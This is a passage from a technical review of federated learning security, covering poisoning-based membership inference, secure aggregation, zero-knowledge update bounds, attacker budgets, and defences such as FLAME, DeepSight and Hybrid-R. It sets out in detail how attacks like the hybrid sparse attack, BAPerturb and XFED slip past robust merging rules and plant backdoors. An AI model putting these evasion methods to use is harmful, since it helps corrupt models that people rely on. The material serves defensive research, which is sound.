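In a separate test without this access, the attacker knew only the updates of the clients they controlled. FedPoisonMIA's accuracy on Texas100 was 3 to 9 points lower, depending on the merging rule and the data. But ten of the 50 clients in this test were hostile, twice the usual share, which probably made up for some of the lost information.

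Privacy attacks could also help poisoning. An attacker who has inferred what honest clients' data contains could choose poisoned examples that the data would not contradict, much as edge-case backdoors rely on rare inputs. There seems to be little direct evidence for this. The test with restricted access shows that knowledge of honest updates helps a hostile client hide, but the attacker in that test read the updates and did not have to infer them from the model.

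### Filtering by angle and adding noise

Mo and colleagues' defence, *Angular Trimmed-mean* (ATM), applies the same kind of test as the example with three honest updates. The server calculates each update's average angle to all the others,

$$\bar{\theta}_k = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{l \ne k}\angle(u_k, u_l),$$

discards the $2b$ updates with the largest averages and takes the mean of the rest. The operator sets $b$.

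With IID data, ATM reduced FedPoisonMIA's accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points compared with plain averaging, depending on the dataset, but the attack was still 71% to 83% accurate. In the experiment that compared ways of choosing masking records, ATM barely reduced the attack's accuracy, from 88.4% with plain averaging to 88.0%.

The researchers also designed an attack against ATM, which repeatedly averages the hostile update with the honest update furthest from it until ATM would accept the result. This attack was 74.3% accurate on Texas100, lower than FedPoisonMIA. The researchers present this as a sign of ATM's resilience, but it is more a sign of the new attack's weakness, since an attacker who knew about ATM could simply use FedPoisonMIA.

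*Differential privacy* adds random noise so that the result depends little on any one person's data. In Mo and colleagues' tests, noise barely helped on Texas100, where FedPoisonMIA still reached 89.0%. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023) concludes that adding enough noise to stop the attack it studies would make the model significantly less useful.

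### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

Clients may also want to protect their training data from the server, because their updates can reveal a lot about it. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 1, 1 and −20. Each pair agrees on a secret number: 7 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. A sends 1 + 7 + 3 = 11, B sends 1 − 7 + 5 = −1, and C sends −20 − 3 − 5 = −28. The secret numbers cancel when the messages are added, so the total is −18, the sum of the original updates. Real systems draw the secret numbers from such a large range that each message looks random. If a client drops out, its secret numbers no longer cancel, so clients give one another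 shares of their secrets in advance, which allow the server to remove the leftover numbers.

The server in this example cannot tell that C sent −20. The median, Krum, FLTrust and ATM all need the individual updates. UpSampling can work from the sum alone, but less accurately. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes robustness and privacy as fundamentally in tension, since robust rules have to inspect and compare contributions that privacy mechanisms are designed to hide.

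Secure aggregation does not stop poisoning-based membership inference either, because the hostile client infers membership from the global model, which the server sends to every participant. Hiding the honest updates would deny the attacker useful information, but it would also prevent the server from running ATM.

Running the usual checks on encrypted updates is possible in principle but slow. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that even comparing two hidden numbers takes a relatively large amount of computation. The program has to do the same amount of work whatever the numbers are, because a shortcut would reveal something about them. The median and the trimmed mean require sorting, which takes many comparisons.

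### Proving that an update is within bounds

The server can avoid most of this work by asking each client for a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing the value. A client can use one to prove that the length of its update does not exceed a limit $\tau$, which gives the server much of the benefit of clipping.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Armadillo*, use the fact that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. After rounding the update to whole numbers, the client finds $a_1$ to $a_4$ such that

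$$\tau^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2.$$

With a limit of 10, the squared length of an update can be at most 100. An update of (5, 7) has a squared length of 74, which leaves 26, and 26 = 5² + 1² + 0² + 0². An update of (8, 9) has a squared length of 145, which leaves −45, and squares cannot add up to a negative number. The client proves that the equation holds without revealing any of the values. It also has to prove that the values are small, because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, which could make a false equation appear true.

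In Armadillo, each client encrypts its update with its own key and splits the key among a committee of about 500 other clients. The server rejects clients with invalid proofs and adds up the remaining encrypted updates. The committee members add up their shares of the corresponding keys, so the server can decrypt the total but no single update. A client that sends an invalid message therefore cannot hold up the others.

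Armadillo takes three message exchanges per training round, compared with 9 to 13 for ACORN-robust, the closest earlier system. In simulations with 1,000 clients, a round took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. Most of the difference came from waiting for slow clients. Ma and colleagues had to estimate how much computation ACORN-robust needed, because its designers had not implemented it. An Armadillo client needed about 1 second of computation and sent 166 kilobytes for a model with roughly 1,000 parameters. With 16,000 parameters, it needed 15 seconds and sent 660 kilobytes.

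Those models are tiny compared with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million parameters. Ma and colleagues say that Armadillo is meant for small models on phones and similar devices. They also acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks can evade limits on an update's length. FedPoisonMIA probably would, since its disguise depends on the update's direction and the attacker could shorten the update to fit the limit.

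Armadillo's privacy guarantee also assumes the server follows the protocol. A hostile server could try to bypass secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients, which amounts to poisoning by the server. Ma and colleagues suggest that each client send the committee a fingerprint of the model it received, so the committee can exclude clients whose fingerprints don't match the majority's.

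*SLVR* (2025) checks how each update affects the model's accuracy, in addition to checking the update's length. Clients contribute private validation data, and a group of computing parties measures the change in accuracy on those data without seeing the data or the update. This could catch a short but harmful update, though a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact might still pass.

### Robust merging on hidden updates

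Other systems run an existing robust rule on updates that no single server can read. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABBR, in which each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers. For instance, it may split 5 into 83 and −78. Each server can add up its parts alone, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply hidden numbers. Krum and FLAME compare every pair of updates, which takes one multiplication per parameter for each pair.

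ABBR shortens the updates before comparing them. Both servers use the same random list of plus and minus signs to combine millions of parameters into a few thousand sums. This requires only addition and subtraction and roughly preserves the distances between updates. The servers use the short versions to choose which clients to accept, then merge those clients' full updates. The table compares one round of FLAME on hidden updates for ResNet-18, with and without this step.

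| Clients | Time without ABBR | Time with ABBR | Data exchanged without ABBR | Data exchanged with ABBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,082 s | 25 s | 1,175 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 16 | 3,884 s | 57 s | 4,435 GB | 0.9 GB |
| 32 | 14,840 s | 133 s | 17,217 GB | 3.7 GB |

Four hours and 17 terabytes per round would rule out almost any real use, but two minutes might be acceptable for a consortium. Shortening the updates reduced robustness only slightly in most tests. Without an attack, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points, for FLAME on CIFAR-10. FoolsGold improved, with one backdoor's success rate falling from 92% to 2.7%. It still accepted the hostile updates, but ABBR also scales down unusually large updates after filtering, which made the hostile ones harmless. The researchers ran the robustness tests without the encryption, so they do not show whether the complete system behaves the same way.

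ABBR does not suit the median or the trimmed mean, because combining parameters destroys the individual values that these rules compare. It also requires two servers that follow the protocol and do not share what they receive. Ma and colleagues point out that this is hard to ensure when one organisation owns both servers.

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) weakens this assumption, requiring only one of the servers to be honest for clients' updates to stay private. Clients encrypt their updates in a form that allows calculation without decryption, and the system multiplies the intermediate results by a secret random number before the servers decrypt them. If three distances are 2, 3 and 50 and the secret number is 7, the servers see 14, 21 and 350. They can sort these values quickly without knowing the true distances, but they still learn that one is 25 times as large as another.

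PRoVeFL supports Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, and lets clients verify that the servers applied the chosen rule correctly. Kasyap and colleagues report that it runs up to 10 times as fast as ELSA and up to 100 times as fast as Prio, two earlier systems that also divide trust between servers. An operator still has to find at least one independent organisation to run a server.

Lesaignoux and colleagues let the server see every update but require it to publish a proof that it compared the updates correctly, excluded those below a similarity threshold and averaged the rest. The proof hides which clients the server rejected, so attackers get less feedback for adjusting their updates. Accuracy fell by less than 4% on average under the attacks they tested, and producing and checking the proofs took minutes. This approach suits a federation that trusts the server with its data but doesn't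 trust it to compute the result correctly.

Giskard, by Touat and colleagues, uses no server. To find the median of each parameter, participants repeatedly answer whether their value is at or below a given number, and small committees of participants count the answers without seeing who gave them. In the nine scattered updates used earlier (−2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4), the median is the fifth value. Four values are at or below 0 and five are at or below 1, so the median is above 0 and no higher than 1. Further questions narrow the range. A hostile participant can change each count by at most one.

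The committees also add noise to the counts, which gives a formal limit on how much the result can reveal about any participant. Secure aggregation alone offers no such protection against someone who studies the global model. In experiments with up to a million participants, Giskard cut the busiest participant's communication almost a thousandfold compared with the closest alternative.

Giskard's guarantees hold only if fewer than a quarter of the participants are hostile and every honest message arrives within a known time. An attacker who can block or delay traffic could break the second condition without compromising any participant. Giskard also inherits the median's weakness with non-IID data.

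## What combining attacks costs the attacker

In many comparisons of combined and single attacks, including the earlier test of blocking with poisoning, the combined attack uses more resources. An attacker with fixed resources needs to know whether putting them all into one attack would do more damage than splitting them.

### A test with equal budgets

Let $H_a(C, \delta)$ be the greatest damage that attack $a$ can do against a given defence if the attacker spends at most $C$ and accepts at most a probability $\delta$ of detection. The gain from combining attacks 1 and 2 is

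$$G = H_{1+2}(C,\delta) - \max\{H_1(C,\delta),\ H_2(C,\delta)\}.$$

Each single attack gets the whole budget and the best settings the attacker can find for it. The combination is worthwhile only if $G$ is positive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has $1,000 and accepts a 5% chance of detection. Poisoning through one client costs $100, and so does blocking one client.

| How the attacker spends the money | Loss of accuracy |
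|---|---|
| Poison through 5 clients ($500) | 10 points |
| Block 5 clients ($500) | 7 points |
| Poison through 10 clients ($1,000) | 18 points |
| Block 10 clients ($1,000) | 12 points |
| Poison through 5 and block 5 ($1,000) | 21 points |

Compared with attacks that use half the resources, the combination seems to add at least 11 points. With equal resources, the gain is 21 − 18 = 3 points. If the combination were also easier to notice, and the attacker had to weaken it to a loss of 16 points to stay within the 5% limit, the gain would be 16 − 18 = −2 points.

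The gain also depends on who the attacker is. An internet provider can easily block traffic but may have no way to take over phones, in which case it can't shift resources from blocking to poisoning.

### Access, knowledge and tuning

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists the ways to gain enough control of phones to alter their updates. An attacker can buy devices for about $25 each and bypass their protections, rent a network of hijacked devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker must then avoid anti-malware services and may need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the target app changes. An attacker with this access could make money from it more directly, for example through stolen logins or ransomware.

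The paper estimates that an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of clients in a large service, but alter the updates of only 0.01%. An attacker who combines the two may therefore have to give up nine in ten of the clients they could otherwise use. Under plain averaging, this still looks worthwhile. On CIFAR-10, model poisoning through 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while data poisoning through 0.1% reduced it by 1.5. On shopping records, the losses were 9.0 and 0.1 points respectively. (For handwritten characters, the paper inconsistently reports the loss from model poisoning as 10 points in the introduction and about 2 in the results.) With a robust rule or simple clipping, neither attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point at these percentages of clients.

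Combined attacks also have more settings to get wrong, which may be why plain data poisoning came first in the FLPoison benchmark. If several clients have to act in the same round, the attacker depends on the server selecting them together. With 100 clients and ten selected at random, four particular clients are selected together about once in 19,000 rounds. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. To be 99% sure that such a round includes at least four hostile clients, the attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100.

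### Stronger updates are easier to filter

*Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2024) measures the trade-off between damage and stealth by varying $z$ in the A Little Is Enough attack. Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which hostile values fall below the honest mean. A larger $z$ makes the attack stronger but easier to detect.

The attack has its own rule for choosing $z$. With 25 clients, five of them hostile, the attacker needs eight honest clients to form a majority of 13. The attacker wants the updates from those eight to lie further from the mean than the hostile updates, in the direction of the attack. The updates from the other 12 of the 20 honest clients, or 60%, don't need to lie that far out, and for a normal distribution this gives a $z$ of about 0.25.

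The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with IID data, where accuracy without an attack was 88.5%. "Escaped" is the share of hostile updates that Multi-Krum accepted, the share of hostile values that the trimmed mean kept, or the share of parameters for which the median was a hostile value.

| $z$ | Multi-Krum: escaped | Accuracy | Trimmed mean: escaped | Accuracy | Median: escaped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
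| 0.25 | 100% | 55.8% | 99.9% | 72.7% | 66% | 45.4% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 45.2% | 98% | 36.4% | 14% | 39.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 45.3% | 63% | 47.9% | 0% | 48.3% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 87.4% | 25% | 45.1% | 0% | 47.5% |

Multi-Krum accepted every hostile update at $z = 1$ but none at $z = 1.5$, where the attack did almost no damage.

At $z = 1$ the median was never a hostile value, but accuracy still fell to 48% because the five hostile values changed which honest value was in the middle. With 20 honest clients, the median lies between the tenth and eleventh values. Adding five hostile values below them all makes it the eighth honest value.

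Clipping has a similar weakness. Özfatura and colleagues tested *centred clipping*, which limits how far an update may lie from the previous round's merged update. Accuracy was 82% at an attack strength of $z = 0.25$ and 50% at both 1 and 1.5. Once malicious updates exceeded the limit, making them stronger did no further damage. However, clipping left their direction largely unchanged, so the damage still built up over many rounds.

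### Strong and quiet changes in one update

The paper's *hybrid sparse attack* tries to avoid the trade-off by making strong changes to a few sensitive parameters and small changes to the rest:

$$u_{a,j} = \begin{cases} \bar{u}_j - z_2\,\sigma_j & \text{if parameter } j \text{ is sensitive} \\ \bar{u}_j - z_1\,\sigma_j & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{u}_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates. The quiet part uses the cautious $z_1$ from A Little Is Enough, and the strong part uses $z_2 = 1.5$. Both parts are model poisoning, so this is a combination within one attack class.

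The attacker finds the sensitive parameters with *network pruning*, which shrinks a neural network by removing the parameters it needs least. An existing pruning algorithm, FORCE, removes parameters step by step until a small, well-connected set remains. The attacker makes the largest changes to this set and to the parameters that pruning normally leaves alone, such as those that normalise the signals between layers. FORCE needs only a small amount of data, which the compromised clients can supply.

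The strong part adds little to the update's overall distance from the mean. If 0.5% of the parameters are sensitive and all standard deviations are equal, the distance grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.995 \times 0.25^2 + 0.005 \times 1.5^2}{0.25^2}} \approx 1.08.$$

Using 1.5 for every parameter would multiply it by six. In practice, sensitive parameters often vary more than others, especially in the network's last layer, so one version of the attack limits how many parameters it changes in that layer. An adaptive version also recalculates $z_1$ every round.

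Özfatura and colleagues report that the first version of the hybrid left 15.5% accuracy under Multi-Krum, while A Little Is Enough left 55.8%. Both attacks used the same number of hostile clients, but A Little Is Enough ran at its cautious default setting. The table instead compares the best version of the hybrid with the best single attack in the paper, including the stronger settings of A Little Is Enough. It shows final accuracy on IID data with five hostile clients out of 25.

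| Merging rule | A Little Is Enough, default setting | Best single attack | Best hybrid version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 55.8% | 45.2% | 14.5% | 30.7 |
| Centred clipping | 80.7% | 40.3% | 33.9% | 6.4 |
| Median | 45.1% | 39.4% | 35.7% | 3.7 |
| Geometric median | 48.7% | 43.2% | 39.5% | 3.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8% | 36.4% | 33.9% | 2.5 |
| Bulyan | 47.1% | 32.8% | 31.3% | 1.5 |

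At equal budgets, the combined attack has a large advantage only against Multi-Krum. Its other gains are small, and several results varied by that much between runs. Against the trimmed mean, doubling $z$ from 0.25 to 0.5 was almost as effective as the combined attack.

The hybrid is more useful to an attacker who does not know which defence the server uses and so cannot choose the best single attack. Averaged over the paper's eight defences, the version with the last-layer limit reduced accuracy to about 39%, compared with 50% for Min-Sum, the best single attack on average. With non-IID data, the averages were about 12% and 33%, and random guessing would give 10%.

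The extra computation is negligible. Generating the basic hybrid for 25 clients took about half a millisecond per round, the same as A Little Is Enough, and the adaptive version took 31 milliseconds. The main tests assume that the attacker knows the honest updates, but the attack was about as strong when it used only the hostile clients' own updates. The tests measured stealth only against the merging rule. An operator who tests the global model would easily notice accuracy falling from 89% to 15%.

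### Staying inside the region a defence accepts

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) starts from the idea that every defence has a boundary. A *hard* boundary, such as Multi-Krum's, excludes any update outside it. A *semi-soft* boundary gives suspicious updates less weight, and a *soft* one reduces their influence gradually. The paper's attack, BAPerturb, looks for updates that the defence would accept and alters them slightly.

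The attacker uses the previous round's merged update, $g$, as an estimate of the centre of the accepted region. For a hard boundary, BAPerturb chooses a starting point $u_i$ for each of $m$ hostile clients by solving

$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_m} \sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - \cos(u_i, g) + \gamma\lVert u_i - g\rVert\bigr), \quad \cos(u_i,g) \ge \cos\theta_{\min}, \quad \lVert u_i - g\rVert \ge M.$$

The objective and the limit on the angle keep the update near the centre so that it looks trustworthy, while the minimum distance $M$ keeps it far enough away to shift the model over many rounds. The attacker then reverses the signs of some entries. For the other two kinds of boundary, the attacker starts from an update with a chosen level of similarity or trust.

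In tests with 1,000 clients and 10% of them selected per round, BAPerturb's success depended heavily on the defence. On MNIST, it made the global model misclassify 88% of images under the geometric median and 72% under Bulyan, while the six earlier attacks caused at most 18% error under either defence. Under FLAME and RoseAgg, which groups and reweights similar updates, the error stayed below 2%. On CIFAR-10, BAPerturb caused 46% error under Multi-Krum, but two older attacks caused 90%, which is no better than guessing.

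Zhao and colleagues say only that fewer than 50% of the clients in these tests were hostile. The results show that the method can work, but without the exact share we cannot judge whether it is worth the resources an attacker would need.

### Attackers who do not communicate

Coordination adds work and risk for the attacker. Many attacks require hostile clients to share their data or honest updates and agree on a poisoned update, often through a command server. Firewalls may detect this traffic, and losing the server can end the attack. The attack in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) needs no such communication. The attacker installs the same code on every compromised client, and each client then works alone.

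The client first trains honestly and obtains an update $u$. It then adds a change of length $\mu$ in the opposite direction:

$$u_a = u - \mu\,\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}.$$

If $\mu$ is larger than the length of $u$, the update reverses. The difficulty is to choose a $\mu$ that does damage but stays within the normal variation between honest clients, which a lone client cannot see. XFED estimates this variation from how much the global model has changed in past rounds. For each parameter it takes the median change, $\text{med}_j$, and the median distance of the changes from that value, $\text{mad}_j$, and calculates

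$$\mu = \lVert \text{med} + \lambda\,\text{mad} \rVert,$$

with $\lambda = 4$ in the main tests. Suppose a model has one parameter, which has changed by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The median is 0.2 and the median distance from it is 0.1, so $\mu = 0.2 + 4 \times 0.1 = 0.6$. An honest update of 0.2 becomes −0.4. The unusual change of 0.9 hardly affects the result.

The table shows by how many points three attacks reduced accuracy on MNIST when 20% of clients were hostile. In Min-Max, hostile clients share their honest updates, and PoisonedFL uses fake clients.

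| Defence | XFED | Min-Max | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 3.6 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.2 |

XFED used less information than Min-Max but did the most damage under five of these six defences, although its lead was small under the first three. XFED clients work alone, which may even help them against FoolsGold, because each starts from its own data and FoolsGold looks for clients with similar updates. FLTrust limited the loss from XFED to less than 9 points on every dataset.

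These results suggest that untargeted attacks, at least, lose little effectiveness when the attacker's clients don't communicate with each other. But XFED also differs from Min-Max in how it sets the attack's strength. To isolate the effect of communication, researchers would have to compare XFED with a version whose clients share their updates.

### Timing and conflicting goals

Different parts of a combined attack may work best at different times. Blocking clients is more effective before the model learns a class, but waiting helps the attacker identify the right clients to block. Poisoning usually works better late in training. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), the model usually recovered when label flipping took place only in the first 75 rounds. When label flipping began at round 75, the damage depended mainly on how many hostile clients the server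 selected in the last few rounds.

Similarly, backdoors fade quickly when planted early. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a word-prediction backdoor lasted a long time if the attacker inserted it after 90% of training, when honest updates mostly reflect each client's peculiarities rather than patterns shared across clients.

An attack can also fail because it starts too late. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that data poisoning usually takes several rounds to have an effect. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) tested starting points from round 1 to round 450 on CIFAR-10, where the model converged at about round 200. Starting between rounds 100 and 200 worked best, and later starts probably left too little time for the backdoor to take hold.

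An attacker who wants to block traffic early in training and poison the model later must keep access to the network and the clients throughout, which takes more resources and raises the risk of discovery. Random client selection also makes the plan less reliable. If the server selects 10% of clients per round, a particular client has a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given consecutive rounds.

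The attacks' goals can also conflict, since an untargeted attack that ruins accuracy may prompt an investigation that exposes a backdoor too. Chen and colleagues found that even a backdoor attack alone can ruin accuracy. On shopping records, the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same share of hostile clients at which DBA reached a high success rate.

A small drop in accuracy is less likely to reveal an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. Combining a backdoor with a mild untargeted attack might therefore go unnoticed, but it would also do less harm.

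### How many clients an attacker can control

Most of the experiments above assume that 10% to 30% of clients are hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for large services. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients. Even their limit of 0.01% for model poisoning would require 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each.

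At such small shares, most rounds contain no hostile client, and Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. This depends on the size of the round. If 0.01% of clients are hostile, a round of 50 clients has a 0.5% chance of including at least one of them, while a round of 5,000 has a 39% chance. Under plain averaging, one huge update is enough to ruin the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues also acknowledge that larger rounds make this attack stronger, and clipping is a remedy that takes little computation.

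The limits in the study are estimates based on surveys and discussions with experts, including people who work on such systems, not counts of compromised phones. It covers only untargeted attacks, so it does not rule out a backdoor that needs few updates. It also measures damage by the model's best accuracy in any round, which can hide a later decline.

The limits do not apply to small consortia. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely there because members are bound by contract and maintain their systems professionally. This argument is reasonable for attacks by outsiders but weaker for attacks by a dishonest employee.

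Among later papers, *BadSampler* (2024) keeps its tests within the proposed ranges, while *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024), which hides existing attacks in a small part of the model, tested with 10% of clients hostile. Its method increased the error in 23 of 24 cases, but by less when the server selected only some clients per round.

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough, arguing that malware that needs no central control could infect far more devices. In their tests, XFED got past several defences when 5% of clients were hostile. But 5% is 50 times the higher of Shejwalkar's two limits, and the main results use 20%, or 10,000 compromised devices in their simulated service of 50,000 clients. The two teams disagree more about what share of clients an attacker could compromise than about what happens at a given share.

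Chen and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them hostile, and randomly selected ten per round. The clients differed in data, computing power and connection quality. Under these conditions, attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong in ideal settings became much less reliable, and adding hostile clients did not always help. On hospital records, edge-case attacks still worked, but DBA, Neurotoxin and model replacement did much worse. Several backdoors still succeeded on images and text. The researchers did not allow the scaled updates that model replacement relies on, which partly explains its poor results.

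Their survey of 14 federated learning platforms also shows that realistic conditions do not always favour the defender, since only three platforms listed a robust merging rule. An attacker has little reason to use elaborate methods of evading such rules when the server uses plain averaging.

The argument that such attacks could happen outside the laboratory still rests on analogy. Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a service like Gboard and compare it to known malware: Triada, which takes control of Android phones; Joker, which steals data through malicious apps; and Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment. These cases show that attackers can silently infect selected devices, but none involved poisoning a federated model.

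## Defences that apply several checks to client updates

A merging rule that stops one kind of attack may do little against another. Zhang and colleagues measured this in their FLPoison benchmark. The table shows their average results on MNIST across eight model poisoning attacks and seven data poisoning attacks. Five of the data poisoning attacks, including model replacement, also alter the update.

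| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning | Attack success under data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 76.7% |
| Clipping | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 29.1% |
| Median | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| DeepSight | 66.3% | 35.7% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 18.8% |

Clipping helped against model poisoning but hardly reduced attack success under data poisoning, because it leaves a backdoored update of normal length unchanged. Krum rejected most backdoors but did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning, probably because the single update it adopts was sometimes malicious. FLTrust did best on both measures, but the server needs trusted data, which in the benchmark came from the same distribution as the clients' data.

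Most defences did much worse with non-IID data. When clients sent an update after each local pass, FLAME's average accuracy under model poisoning fell from 94.4% with IID data to 55.0% with non-IID data, and Krum's fell from 70.4% to 45.5%. Non-IID data alone accounts for little of this, since accuracy without an attack fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%. FLTrust's average accuracy fell by seven points. Averaged over both datasets and both training methods, FLTrust kept about 80% accuracy under model poisoning with non-IID data, while the next best defence kept about 66%.

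Each attack in FLPoison ran alone, so the averages do not show how well a defence works against two attacks in the same round. They do suggest that a server should combine defences. This was necessary under blocking and poisoning, where only clipping and UpSampling together restored accuracy. But extra checks also reject more honest clients' updates. Suppose a server runs three checks, each of which misses 30% of hostile updates and rejects 5% of honest ones. If the errors are independent and an update has to pass all three checks, only 2.7% of hostile updates get through, but the server also rejects 14% of honest ones. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a client with unusual data may fail every check, and an attacker who knows the checks can design an update that passes them all.

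### Filtering, clipping and noise in FLAME

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) matches three layers of defence to three kinds of backdoored update. Heavy training on poisoned data produces an update with an unusual direction. Scaling produces one with a normal direction but an unusual length. An attacker who constrains the training carefully can keep both direction and length normal.

FLAME first groups updates by direction and removes those that point away from the rest. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length $S$ of the round's updates. Finally, it adds random noise to the merged model to blur whatever remains of a backdoor. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the standard deviation of the noise is

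$$\sigma = \frac{S}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come from differential privacy, and smaller values mean more noise.

Suppose seven honest updates point in similar directions and have lengths from 0.6 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. Three hostile clients also send updates. A's has length 1 and is at a right angle to the honest ones, B's has length 20 and points in the usual direction, and C's has length 1 and looks normal. Grouping removes A's update. The median length is 1, so clipping shrinks B's update from length 20 to 1. Neither step affects C's update, so only the noise can weaken it.

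The layers depend on one another. Noise strong enough to remove backdoors by itself would ruin the model's ordinary accuracy, but filtering and clipping reduce the amount needed. If grouping misses A, clipping does not help because A's update already has a normal length. If grouping removes three honest clients with unusual data, B and C supply two of the six remaining updates instead of two of nine. The noise formula does not compensate for this because it depends on the median length, not on how many hostile updates got through. Nguyen and colleagues found that combining the three methods without tuning them either failed to remove the backdoor or harmed the model.

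FLAME's grouping step is also designed to handle simultaneous attacks. An attacker who plants two different backdoors creates three kinds of update, so a defence that always divides updates into two groups may put one of the backdoors in the honest group. FLAME uses HDBSCAN, which determines the number of groups from how densely the updates cluster and treats isolated ones as outliers.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence and controls fewer than half of the clients. They report that FLAME removed backdoors from models for image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection with a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy. They do not address untargeted attacks, arguing that a server can detect these by testing the submitted models. That may be too optimistic, since the untargeted XFED attack described earlier was highly effective against FLAME on MNIST.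 However, FLAME did well against Dou and colleagues' mixture of two backdoors.

### How DeepSight judges groups of clients

DeepSight is designed to avoid rejecting honest clients just because their updates are unusual. Like FedGuard and SafeFL, it checks how a client's model behaves. According to Zhang and colleagues, it groups similar clients by comparing their models' predictions, the size of the changes in each update and the direction of some of those changes.

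DeepSight also counts how many of a client's changes exceed a threshold. A client that trained on many classes should have more large changes in the part of the model that produces the final prediction than one that concentrated on the attacker's label. DeepSight flags clients whose counts are low compared with the median, then accepts or rejects each group of clients based on how many of them it flagged.

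Judging whole groups can correct isolated mistakes, since an honest client with a low count can survive if the rest of its group looks normal. Mistakes in the grouping are more serious. The server accepts a hostile client placed in an honest group, and it could reject several hospitals together because they all treat mainly one disease. In FLPoison's test with non-IID data and an update after each local pass, DeepSight's accuracy under model poisoning on MNIST averaged 36%, compared with 47% for plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DeepSight's settings, which have to suit the data. DeepSight is also less reliable against some mixtures of attacks, as its results against Trim and DBA together showed.

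### Choosing between existing rules

Yue and colleagues designed a defence for a server that knows neither the attack nor the number of attackers. The defence has two versions, and both run several existing rules on the same updates.

*Hybrid-R* uses a small reference dataset, with 100 examples in the main tests. In each round, it calculates the global model that each rule would produce and keeps the one with the lowest error on the reference data:

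$$f^{(t)} = \arg\min_{f_j}\ \text{error}\bigl(w_t + \eta f_j(u_1,\dots,u_n)\bigr).$$

If three rules would produce models with errors of 0.9, 0.4 and 1.3, the server uses the second rule, and it can switch to another in the next round if the attack changes. A mistake by one rule does no harm if another produces a good model and the server can identify that model using the reference data. However, testing on clean examples is unlikely to detect a backdoor. If a backdoored model has an error of 0.40 and a clean one 0.42, Hybrid-R chooses the backdoored model.

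*Hybrid-NR* needs no reference data. It passes the merged update from each rule to FreqFed. If an attack skews the results of three of five rules in the same way, those poisoned results may form the largest group, which FreqFed averages. Yue and colleagues also considered using only clients that every rule accepts, but the rules disagreed so often that there might be no such clients.

In tests on three tasks, every existing rule failed in at least one case. Centred clipping, for example, collapsed under an attack that exploits the record of past updates that the defence uses. When the attacks were run separately, both hybrids kept the average loss of accuracy well below 10 points, even when 30% to 50% of clients were hostile. They also outperformed each individual rule against the mixtures of Neurotoxin and an untargeted attack described earlier, and remained robust when the attacks alternated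 between rounds.

These are among the few direct tests of a defence against combined attacks, but they measure only the loss of overall accuracy, even for backdoor attacks. A backdoor that leaves accuracy intact would be counted as harmless, so the results support the hybrid defences mainly as protection against loss of overall accuracy.

Yue and colleagues also attacked their own defence. In *TrapSetter*, the attacker estimates the next global model, $\tilde{w}$, and searches nearby for a model with the lowest possible accuracy:

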